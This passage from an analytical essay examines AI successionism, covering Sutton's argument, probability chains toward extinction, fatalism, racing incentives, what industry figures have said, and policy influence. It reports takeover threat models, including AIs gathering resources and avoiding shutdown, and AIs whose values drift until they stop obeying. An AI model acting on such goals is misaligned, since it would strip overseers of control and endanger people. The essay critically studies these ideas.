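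The third step is plausible as a claim about technology. Patel mentioned AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which beat AlphaGo. Human ability was not the limit in Go, and there is no obvious reason it should be elsewhere. But "we won't stop" is a prediction about what people will choose, and Sutton supports it only with the first step.

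The fourth step matters most, because it is the only one about losing control. The best evidence for it is our own species. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends on human decisions, mostly because humans are better at planning, talking and passing on what they learn. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) also summarises the more general argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A superintelligent AI would be good at both.

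Among humans, though, the most intelligent people are rarely in charge. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but Harry Truman, who never finished college, decided to use it. Votes, money, armies and other people's loyalty all bring power, and intelligence doesn't reliably secure any of them. Sutton could reply that the gap in intelligence between Truman and the physicists was small compared with the gap between a human and a superintelligence. That is a strong reply, and it should worry anyone who expects to outwit such a machine. But it relies on very few examples, since humans are the only species that has ever been so far ahead of the rest.

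A powerful mind would take over only if it also had a goal that led it to take power for itself. Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which doesn't specify what those goals are. If an AI's only goal were to carry out its owner's instructions, its intelligence would make the owner more powerful. Nobody yet knows how to build such a superintelligence reliably, but that is an unsolved engineering problem, and it would be premature to conclude from it that a takeover is inevitable.

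Humans could also give up control without a fight. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, later one of the Mechanize founders, described how this might happen. People would retire once their work was worth little, and would hand AIs the real power while keeping the official titles. The AIs would serve people well at first, but the AIs' values would drift, and one day they would stop obeying. Barnett called this outcome "very bad" but gave it no more than a 50% chance, mainly because people could use AI to foresee it and work out how to prevent it. Kulveit noticed that the 2025 essay leaves out this reason to think the outcome avoidable. Barnett replied that his views had changed less than it seemed. He still thinks it would be bad if AIs took power by force, but he expects a peaceful transfer through law and trade would probably be good or at least neutral.

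Even if all four steps hold, they don't establish that humans will lose control to machines. Sutton's conclusion would also come true if power went to humans who had used AI to make themselves more intelligent. Many people would dislike a world run by a few billionaires with brain implants, but humans would still control it.

### From losing control to dying out

Chimpanzees survive even though they have no say in what happens to the world. An AI that cared about humans even slightly could keep them alive with a tiny share of its resources, but one that didn't care at all might take what they need to live. So whether humans would survive a takeover depends mainly on what the AI wanted, which neither Sutton nor the Mechanize founders claim to know. Andrew Critch is right that humans without power would have no way to protect themselves, but his view that they must keep some power to survive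 is too strong if an AI could want to protect them.

The slow economic route raises the same problem. Drago quotes an article in which Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett thinks people will survive on investments, welfare payments, charity, help from relatives and a few jobs for which customers prefer a human, and that an automated economy will be rich enough to support everyone easily.

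A commenter asked Barnett what would happen if AIs legally bought up the farmland and used it for something else. He said it would be bad if many people died as a result, but he considered it unlikely. He may be right that feeding everyone would be cheap, but a ruler who can easily afford to feed people doesn't always do it. Drago compares the situation to countries that live on oil. Qatar looks after its citizens well, but in many others the government gets its money from oil and neglects people whose work it doesn't need. If humans had neither work to offer nor any means of revolt, they would depend entirely on the goodwill of whoever was in charge, which would be dangerous but wouldn't always lead to their deaths.

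### What three likely steps add up to

Suppose each link in the chain has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The other rows show what happens when one link is weaker.

| Someone builds superhuman AI | Humans then lose control | Humans then die out | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 41% |
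| 90% | 60% | 90% | 49% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 24% |

These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how confident someone must be to call extinction inevitable. For the whole chain to be 99% certain, each link would have to be about 99.7% certain. Hardly any forecast about technology or politics deserves that much confidence.

The method can also understate a danger. If you divide any prediction into ten steps and give each a 90% chance, the total falls to 35%, so someone who wants a danger to look small can keep adding steps. The steps also affect each other. If companies build superhuman AI despite serious warnings, they are probably careless, which makes losing control more likely. AI could also help to kill everyone without taking over, for example if terrorists used it to design a virus.

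A 73% chance of extinction would also be horrifying. Nobody would board a plane with a 73% chance of crashing. But the table also gives a reason to act. If better safety research lowered the chance of losing control from 90% to 60%, the chance of extinction would fall by about 24 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save almost 2 billion lives on average, even though the chance of extinction would still be just under 50%.

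### The idle argument

Fatalism is the view that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does, so trying to prevent it is pointless. Ancient philosophers called one argument for it the idle argument, because anyone who believed it would never do anything. Cicero gives the example of a sick man. According to the argument, the man is fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so he has no reason to call one.

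The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate, but he saw what was wrong with this argument. Perhaps the man is fated to recover because he will call a doctor. Then the call is as fated as the recovery, and he would not have recovered without it. Chrysippus gave the example of a wrestler fated to compete at the Olympic games. It would be silly to conclude that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent.

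Even if physics had fixed the whole future in advance, it wouldn't follow that our actions make no difference, because they would be among the causes of that future. A likely outcome can also depend heavily on what we do. A teacher may say that a boy has a 90% chance of failing his exam because she expects him not to study. Her forecast could be accurate, but it would be a bad reason for him not to study.

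The same mistake can lead to despair among people who dread extinction by AI. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 90% may decide there is no point in working on safety or campaigning for a treaty, but the 90% may already include a guess that most people will do neither. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) calls the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI, "explicitly fatalistic", but also says the institute thinks political will and international cooperation could still prevent the catastrophe. A fatalist would think nothing could prevent it, so the word isn't quite right.

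A pessimist can avoid the idle argument by claiming that every available action has been considered and none would help. That claim can at least be tested against evidence, but it would need a lot of support and would have to cover actions that nobody has thought of yet. The claim may also become true later. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the view that humans will have several checkpoints at which they can step in if AI becomes dangerous. A hostile superintelligence could probably foresee and block any attempt to stop it, so the most important checkpoints may be those before anyone builds one.

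The Mechanize founders don't make the idle argument in its pure form, because they admit that people can delay automation. Drago asks why they recruit engineers if the outcome is inevitable, but they could fairly reply that the engineers will bring it about sooner. They also say that barriers "will only delay the inevitable". But delaying the inevitable is often worthwhile. A doctor who cures a child of leukaemia only delays the child's death, and the founders themselves promise medical cures that will help people live much longer.

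How an outcome comes about can matter as much as when. A commenter under Kulveit's post says that you can stop a car by braking gently or by driving it into a wall, and that the difference matters to the people inside. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees with the founders that technology does much to shape societies, but points out that plenty of water never reaches the sea, and that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. He thinks the British Empire was bound to break up, but notes that Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died. Even if superhuman AI is bound to arrive, it matters whether it arrives before or after researchers learn to control it.

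Keller also thinks that delay would do harm, because AI could save many lives. This is the founders' best argument for building AI quickly. Barnett says that faster progress could save billions of people through new medicines, that a violent takeover is unlikely, and that a pause wouldn't make it much less likely. If he is right about all three, he has a good case for building AI quickly and doesn't need to claim that it is inevitable. That claim wouldn't repair his case if he were wrong about the danger.

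Developers sometimes offer a more personal version of the argument, that if they don't build dangerous AI, someone else will. Drago compares this to a soldier's excuse that he was only following orders. The comparison is harsh, but developers can't consistently use this excuse while claiming credit for AI's cures. If other people would have built the same thing at the same time, a developer who joins in does no extra harm but also saves no extra lives.

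### Believing it can help to make it true

Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company that expects its rivals to go ahead whatever it does has little reason to hold back. Its rivals see it racing and draw the same conclusion about it.

Suppose two companies would both prefer a world in which neither builds a dangerous AI. Each values that outcome at 10. If both race to build it, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 7, and the one that held back gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other company holds back. Then holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is more than 4/7, or about 57%. If each company thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will hold back, both hold back. If each thinks the chance is 40%, both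 race, and each gets 4 instead of 10. The technology and incentives are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from what each company believes the other will do.

Belief doesn't always have this effect. If winning the race alone were worth 12 instead of 7, each company would do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do. Optimistic speeches wouldn't change that, and the companies would need an outside authority to inspect them and punish cheating. People who say that AI can't be stopped often assume that this is the real situation. It may be for companies that think they can control what they build. But for anyone who thinks the winner would die along with the losers, winning alone can't be worth more than everyone holding back.

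The people who gain most from the AI race are among those who describe it as inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and argues that they present the decisions of particular companies and investors as a historical process that no one chose. Altman, for example, writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", as if it were already laid out.

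Such stories can also limit what lawmakers consider. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach found that participants used their accounts of AI's past and future to argue for particular kinds of regulation and to make the alternatives look infeasible or even anti-American. If lawmakers reject an untried policy because they think it is infeasible, it has no chance to work.

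Predicting a disaster can lead people to prevent it. In the 1970s, scientists warned that certain chemicals would destroy the ozone layer. Governments believed them and restricted the chemicals, and the worst predicted damage never happened. Someone who is convinced that AI will probably kill everyone, but doesn't believe that trying to stop it is useless, may therefore do more to prevent it than someone who thinks it probably won't happen.

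## How common are these views, and why do people hold them?

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people building AI would accept human extinction, which matters if their beliefs affect what they build. The evidence consists of public statements by famous people, journalists' accounts of what others say in private, and some numbers, most of which measure something else. It leaves little doubt that some people at the leading AI companies hold this view and that most people in the field don't, but any estimate of the minority's size is a guess.

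### What Thiel and Musk said

In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the technology investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", and when Douthat remarked that he was hesitating, he said "Well, I don't know" and that there were "so many questions implicit in this". Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes.

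Torres (2025) reports in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that, shortly before Thiel's "yes", Douthat had mentioned that a number of people in AI hope to create a successor species or to merge mind and machine. Right after the "yes", Thiel said that changing sex was too small a transformation for him, and that he wanted people to change their hearts, minds and entire bodies.

So Thiel may have hesitated more over what counts as the human race than over whether it should last. Someone who hopes that people will become immortal and very different from us can't easily say whether the human race will then have endured. Thiel was also unenthusiastic about uploading his mind, saying "I'd rather have my body". Even Torres, a harsh critic, doesn't think Thiel endorses replacing people with separate AIs. Most people would have said at once that the human race should endure, and it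 is reasonable to find the pause unsettling in someone so powerful, but the pause is poor evidence that he is an AI successionist.

Elon Musk is harder to interpret because his statements have changed. In 2014, he said he hoped humanity was not just a "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that this was "unfortunately" increasingly probable. On 5 October 2026, he no longer expressed regret when he replied to a post about his 2014 use of the term, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

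*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that Musk's statement alarmed many readers. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk, the richest man in the world, was "ready to replace humans with machines". Geoffrey Miller, another critic, wrote that Musk's "endgame is finally clear". Dean Ball, who works for Musk's rival OpenAI, took him to mean that we are building a successor species. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) gives a milder reading, that Musk had reframed his old warning while still stressing the risks of AI.

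In the post, Musk doesn't say that humans should or will die out. Months before he wrote it, Ginevra Davis pointed out in Arena Magazine that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up. The program just stops running. But Musk called an outcome a success without mentioning whether any humans would be alive to see it, which someone who cared mainly about human survival would probably have mentioned. He also builds rockets and AI, so he has a commercial reason to like the idea of superintelligence in space.

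Musk said more in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, released two weeks later. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, he said that AI still threatened human survival but that no individual could stop the race to build it. He expected humans to lose control and compared their position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He wanted developers to make AI curious and truthful so that it would find humanity worth keeping. Huxiu's account is an edited translation, so it can't establish his exact wording, but if the gist is right, Musk has accepted disempowerment and still hopes to avoid extinction.

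Other famous people appear on lists of successionists on much weaker evidence. Vox mentions that the investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Sam Altman once told Guillaume Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". Andreessen's remark shows sympathy with a movement whose members disagree about replacing humanity, and Altman's sounds like banter.

### What people say in private

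Private remarks may be more revealing, since public figures have good reason not to tell a newspaper that human extinction would be acceptable. The fullest account comes from Sigal Samuel of Vox, who attended Daniel Faggella's Worthy Successor symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The event was invitation-only, and Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. Attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI, as well as people from think tanks that work on US policy. The audience applauded Faggella's talk loudly.

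The guests disagreed more than the event's title suggests. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should be "a tool that allows human flourishing". At drinks afterwards, Samuel met transhumanists who wanted to keep some version of humanity going, and others who wanted descendants that were no longer human at all. A biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with us and then direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group of people to make the transition. Samuel considered the AI company researcher who was "okay" with extinction "on the cosmic level", and who was also there, even more radical than the biologist.

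Being in the room doesn't show that an AI employee is a successionist, since Carson and Samuel were there too. People go to such events because they are curious, were invited by a friend or want to argue. Even if every guest had agreed with Faggella, we could infer very little from the number of guests about how common the view is. Suppose that 20,000 people work at the leading AI companies and that 1% of them would accept extinction. That would be 200 people, enough to fill a hall and make the view seem common to a visiting reporter.

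Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view". But Faggella told Carson that they were in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". He was at least partly joking, but he has good reason to know how hard it is to find people who agree with him.

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a different attitude, which she found more widespread. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier. A man who builds AI at one of the big companies told her that once superintelligence exists, which "we cannot stop at this point", the only future he could see for humanity was rule by an AI, ideally a kind one. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but it was much better than his greatest fear, "which is that we might all die".

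This man believes that disempowerment is inevitable, but he doesn't approve of it and he dreads extinction, so he is not a successionist. Teslo found his way of thinking common among people she met, many of whom regard "handover" to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. The blogger Scott Alexander has written that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. When Alexander argued in a separate open letter against banning superhuman AI forever, some readers took him to favour disempowerment in a utopia. Torres considers him a pro-extinctionist, so whether he is counted as one depends on who does the classifying.

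Teslo overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. But she writes that successionism "doesn't seem like a popular or common position", and that most people she discusses want humanity to survive. Her observation deserves some weight because her essay would be more dramatic if the view were common in San Francisco. However, she bases it on three weeks of conversations, not a survey.

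The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier gives a more alarming account. In an interview that Torres quotes, he said he meets many AI workers who believe "it would be good to wipe out people". He said some of them think it unethical to have a "bio baby", because parents might become too attached to the biological world to commit to AI. Lanier has known the industry for decades, unlike Teslo. But "many" could mean ten people or a thousand, and people tend to remember a colleague who argues against having babies better than colleagues with more ordinary concerns.

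Reporters hear too little from people who hold these views but fear for their jobs. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that Michael Druggan, an xAI employee, announced that he no longer worked there because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". It describes the opinions in those posts as accelerationist. Colleagues who agreed with him would have had a good reason to keep quiet. Reporters also hear too much from people who enjoy shocking them, so nobody knows whether the views are more or less common than news coverage suggests.

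### Where "5 to 10 percent" comes from

People who discuss successionism online often say that 5% to 10% of those working in AI would accept human replacement. The most likely source is Andrew Critch, who also coined the word. According to AI Frontiers, he estimates that about 5% of AI professionals believe that AI will be fitter for survival than we are, and that we should "just go extinct like almost all species eventually do". It also reports his estimate that about 10% are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better if it replaces us.

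Critch gives no sample, questionnaire or method for either number, so they seem to be his impressions of people he has met. He is a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has spent years among AI developers, so his impressions are worth more than most, but they are still guesses. The two numbers describe different groups, so the share who accept extinction for either reason is between 10%, if everyone in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one, and 15%, if nobody belongs to both. The popular version understates this share because it treats the numbers as the lower and upper ends of one range.

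The essay that reports the estimates sets out to show that utilitarians at AI companies are a "severe insider threat", because utilitarianism can imply that humans should be replaced with blissful machines. Its evidence about particular people at Anthropic consists largely of marriages, a shared house and links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction. Its real concern is that they might accept a risk of extinction for the sake of a better future. That is a legitimate worry, but it is different from endorsing extinction. Many people who would hate to see humanity end also accept some risk of it, including anyone who works on advanced AI and takes the danger seriously.

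A proper survey would not be hard to do. If researchers surveyed 400 randomly chosen AI professionals and 40 of them accepted extinction, the true share would probably be within about three percentage points of 10%. Respondents would need anonymity, or people in Druggan's position would lie. The wording would matter even more. Someone might accept replacement by conscious machines after a peaceful decline in births, but not a massacre, and someone else might want a posthuman future only if they could be part of it. Torres would count both as pro-extinctionists, and a single question about "AI taking over from humanity" would put them in the same category as Alexander.

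### What researchers have measured

No representative survey seems to have asked AI researchers or the public whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Torres jokes that of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth, "approximately 8.3 billion" don't want a superintelligence to take over. Nearly everyone would guess that this is roughly right, but it isn't a poll result.

The large surveys measure how likely respondents think extinction is. In one, described in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, 2,778 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A typical answer was 5%.

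The chance of extinction that researchers estimate has almost nothing to do with how many of them would accept it, although the 5% estimate happens to be close to Critch's guesses about acceptance. A researcher who puts the chance at 50% may be desperate to prevent extinction, while a convinced successionist may put it at 1% because he expects governments to ban superintelligence. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, and a respondent who favours handing over power voluntarily might not count that as disempowerment.

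Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports an online panic in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation post and millions of people learned that experts were discussing odds of 10%, 20% or more that AI would kill everyone. Some people who believe such odds build AI anyway because they expect rivals to build it if they don't, because they think they would be more careful than those rivals, or because they hope AI will cure diseases. Others may not mind if humanity goes extinct. We can't tell a person's reason from their forecast alone.

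*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some indirect evidence on values. The study used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and labelled each premise as a claim about present facts, the future, causes, definitions or values. The study then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and the models looked for premises that contradicted each other. They marked a disagreement as a "root" if it didn't depend on any other.

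For the 7,477 pairs in which the models found conflicting premises, the averages were as follows. Definitions account for the small remainder.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| The future | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests mostly disagreed about what AI will do and why. Differences in values, such as whether extinction would be bad, are not near the top of the last column. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

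The 11.1% is not a share of people, and the guests of one podcast don't represent the AI industry. The method may also miss some successionists. Verdon, who appeared on the podcast in 2023, is "at peace" with a future in which unmodified humans die out. A count of optimists and pessimists could easily group him with someone like LeCun, who is optimistic because he expects humans to be safe. Guests also left more than two fifths of their value claims unstated, so the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues reply that an earlier project also found that opposing experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, even though those experts talked for months and had every chance to explain their values.

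### Kulveit's explanation

Some people accept replacement because an argument persuaded them. Derek Shiller reached his conclusion from premises about future generations, and a total utilitarian who believes machines could be far happier than humans can take the idea seriously without a psychological motive. But most engineers don't form their opinions by reading population ethics. Jan Kulveit thinks the idea has another advantage that would help it spread even if every argument for it were bad.

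In *The memetics of AI successionism*, Kulveit treats beliefs as memes, in the original sense of ideas that pass from mind to mind and change as they go. Some spread because they are true and useful, and others because they relieve discomfort. He borrows a theory from neuroscience called predictive processing, which holds that the brain keeps a model of the world and tries to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it perceives. A clash between two parts of the model causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. An idea that removes this discomfort is attractive whether or not it is true.

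An engineer who trains AI models might think of herself as a good person, yet find no mistake in the argument that a much more powerful mind might not leave humans in control. She could resign, but she likes her work and her colleagues. She could decide that the risk is small, or that it is better for careful people like her to build AI than for careless ones. Kulveit thinks these are the more common solutions. Or she could decide that it would be good for AI to replace humanity, and that by helping to build it she is taking part in the most important event since the origin of life. She could then keep her job and her good opinion of herself without finding a mistake in the argument.

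Kulveit lists other sources of discomfort. People are sad to think that machines will surpass everything they are proud of. They dread extinction and would rather not think about it. They want to be on the winning side. They have also grown up with the idea that technology makes life better, which it mostly has, so they find it hard to believe the next invention could be a disaster. He expects the pressure to be strongest for people who work close to advanced AI, and to grow as AI improves.

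Nobody has to invent a new philosophy to relieve this pressure, because the parts are already lying around. Kulveit groups them by what they do:

- **Human failings.** If humans are cruel, irrational and bad for the planet, losing them seems less tragic. He quotes a post by Faggella saying that "dumb apes forever" would be a "dumbass ending for earth life".
- **The rights of AI.** Many people grew up admiring those who fought racism, so it is uncomfortable to hear that preferring humans is another form of bigotry. The idea that AIs are our children also makes it seem natural for them to inherit the world.
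- **Destiny.** If progress leads inevitably to machines, then nobody is to blame for building them, and opposing them looks foolish.
- **The glory of power.** Kulveit sees an echo of the Italian Futurists, some of whom became fascists, in Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which paraphrases their founder and declares that "we are not victims, we are conquerors".

AIs may spread some of these ideas themselves. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious and forms a close bond with its user is more likely to get the user's help, so such personas tend to multiply where nobody moderates them. Companies counter this by training their assistants to seem harmless and content. Kulveit expects these pressures to produce more talk of partnership and cosmic evolution than open calls for AI to replace humans, but he isn't sure of the overall effect.

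Kulveit's account is plausible, and Musk's career fits it well. He was afraid of superintelligence in 2014, spent the next decade founding companies that build AI, and now calls its spread to the stars a success. But one career is weak evidence, and a theory about motives can be made to fit almost anyone. Hans Moravec is a possible counterexample, since he wrote cheerfully about machine successors in 1988, when nobody was close to building one. Kulveit could answer that he is explaining why the idea spreads now, not who thought of it first.

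One reader of the essay doubted that successionists feel the tension at all. Kulveit may be assuming that other people's minds work like his own. Perhaps successionists have always believed that progress is good, never thought seriously about what could go wrong, and so have no fear or sadness to get rid of. That seems to fit Larry Page, as others remember him, better than Kulveit's explanation does. Someone who uses successionism to cope with fear may need help with the fear, while someone who was never afraid may just need to hear the argument that AI is dangerous.

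Researchers could test the two accounts by following people over time. If Kulveit is right, engineers should become more accepting of replacement after they join an AI company, especially if they already believed AI was dangerous. A single survey would not be enough, because even if it found more successionists inside the companies than outside, the successionists might have already liked the idea when they applied.

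### Could the same be said of AI safety?

Another reader objected that it is bad form to explain your opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He compared the essay to a general guide to cognitive bias that kept using Republicans as its example. He would have preferred three separate pieces: a neutral one about how ideologies spread, one refuting successionism, and only then one explaining why people believe it.

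The reader also thought that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety. It could say that a young man who fears AI will kill everyone gets to be a hero trying to save the world, on the right side of history. He has friends who share his fear and employers who pay him to work on it, and old stories about the end of the world have prepared him to believe it. Accelerationists have long called people like him neurotic, and the reader thought Kulveit had written a more sophisticated version of the same attack.

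Kulveit largely accepted the comparison. He replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the ideology of AI doom and had made notes on it, though nothing close to a draft. He added that others had already written good pieces about it for the same audience. He said that readers get confused when he explains the theory without an example, and that any example would have annoyed somebody because explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it. But he agreed that he could have used several examples.

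That is a fair reply to the charge of singling out one side. It leaves the complaint about order partly unanswered, although Kulveit had said openly that he was setting aside whether successionism is true, and had listed a few counterarguments in an appendix. A third reader defended him, arguing that people in the industry who openly want to replace humanity are dangerous and that the essay shows how someone can become one of them. Showing this is probably the essay's best use. Kulveit himself advises readers to pause when they feel drawn to an elegant way out of their worries about AI, especially one that makes them the hero, and an engineer can apply that advice to her own thinking without accusing anyone.

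Knowing why people hold a belief can reduce how much we should learn from the fact that they hold it, but it can't show that the belief is false. A doctor who loves discovering rare diseases may still be right that a patient has one. But if a tenth of AI engineers would come to welcome replacement whether or not it was a good idea, a survey finding that a tenth of them welcome it is no evidence that it is a good idea or a bad one. The same applies to safety researchers' fears, to the extent that they would be afraid regardless of the danger.

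## Have these views shaped AI policy?

In May 2026 Sigal Samuel of Vox wrote that AI successionists "are building real political power". Her evidence is that people from think tanks that work on US policy attended Daniel Faggella's symposium, and that technology leaders with accelerationist sympathies have become close to the Trump administration. This suggests that some successionists are in a position to influence officials. But no law, order or vote is clearly known to have come out differently because of the belief that AI may rightly replace humanity.

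The belief could still affect policy indirectly. A successionist can argue against controls on AI using reasons that appeal to people who don't want to be replaced. Rich admirers of accelerationism can fund election campaigns. Officials who want humans to stay in charge may decide that nobody can stop the race to build AI, and so try to win it.

### Sutton's case against "centralized control"

Richard Sutton is probably the most eminent scientist who both expects AI to succeed us and urges people to resist controls on it. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he told a conference in Edmonton in 2025 that centralised control includes letters calling for a pause, attempts to align AI with people's goals, limits on computing power, and "safety" generally. He compared these to controls on people, such as restrictions on speech,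 tariffs and economic sanctions, and called the arguments for the two "eerily similar" because he thinks both come from fear.

He would prefer "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals still benefit each other, as a baker and her customers do. In a lecture in Singapore that June, described in NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world" and said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He worries that central authorities would abuse their power and become authoritarian, or slow everything down.

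It is reasonable to fear concentrated power. An agency that could stop anyone from training a dangerous model would need to know what goes on in every large data centre, and a bad government could use that knowledge against its critics.

But cooperation usually depends on rules that somebody enforces. The baker's customers trust her bread partly because inspectors check her kitchen and courts punish fraud. A treaty between the United States and China to limit AI would also be cooperation between parties with different goals, so we can't use Sutton's distinction to decide whether to oppose it. A lack of regulation also wouldn't spread power widely. A few companies own much of the computing power that the largest models need, and without rules they would make the important decisions themselves.

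Sutton's own proposal runs into this problem. In Singapore he suggested changing the environment AIs live in, rather than the AIs themselves, so that AIs find it natural to cooperate. This is sensible up to a point, since people cheat less when they don't gain from it. But making sure that people don't gain from cheating is a large part of what laws and regulators do.

He also questions the motives of people who warn about AI. In Shanghai in September 2025, he said that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some do benefit, since safety groups raise money from worried donors and a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But companies that sell AI benefit when the public isn't afraid, so motives don't show which side is right.

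Someone who wants humans to run the world forever could accept all of Sutton's reasons for distrusting central control, but his belief in succession also weakens the case for safety rules. In Singapore he predicted that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good", in which case safety rules would only delay the benefits. A few months later, however, he told Dwarkesh Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, which is a reason to have some rules.

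There is little evidence that Sutton has changed any government's policy. Nearly 600 people attended his Singapore lecture and more than 4,000 watched it online. Canada's new AI minister, Evan Solomon, sent a short video greeting that was shown before Sutton's talk in Edmonton, but Solomon spoke only of AI's potential and the need for a thoughtful strategy. Canada had no general AI law at the time, but Sutton's talk wasn't the cause, because the government's bill had already lapsed in January when Parliament was suspended.

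Sutton may have more effect through his research. He co-founded the Openmind Research Institute, which gives away everything it discovers so that, as he put it, "no country can dominate and control" the results. If Openmind makes an important advance, a treaty restricting AI research would be harder to enforce because the knowledge would already be public.

### What Andreessen wrote

Marc Andreessen has much more money and political access than Sutton. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

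The first claim may well be true. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But if there is also a chance that AI will kill all 8 billion of us, a delay could save lives by giving researchers time to make it safer. In this example, a year's delay would result in fewer deaths on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points, or 1 in 1,300. Andreessen could reply that the chance of extinction is too small for a delay to reduce it by that much, but he would have to defend that forecast, and calling delay murder doesn't do so.

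He lists "existential risk" first among the names for what he calls a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. The list also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", so he treats people who fear extinction and people who worry about present harms as part of the same campaign. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that starts with the online accounts of Guillaume Verdon and his co-author bayeslord. The list also includes Nick Land, a British philosopher who predicted that nothing human would make it out of the near future. Land is the source of Andreessen's phrase "techno-capital machine", which means technology and markets driving each other forward. But Andreessen can't agree with everyone on the list, which also names Andy Warhol and Bertrand Russell, who spent much of his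 later life campaigning against nuclear weapons.

The text strongly suggests that Andreessen does not want humanity to die out. He calls the techno-capital machine "not anti-human" and says that "all the machines work for us". He lists depopulation among his enemies and hopes that the world's population will grow to 50 billion or more. He also predicts that technology will always create more work for people, which is almost the opposite of what the founders of Mechanize expect. He may be badly wrong that the machines will keep working for us, but underestimating the danger of extinction is a different mistake from thinking extinction would be fine.

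### What the money was for

In August 2025, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future launched with about $100 million to spend on American elections. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors.

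State laws matter because Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. If the federal government blocked the states' rules without replacing them, AI companies would have few safety rules to follow. Supporters of national rules reply that complying with fifty different sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small companies, which is a fair point regardless of one's views on humanity's future.

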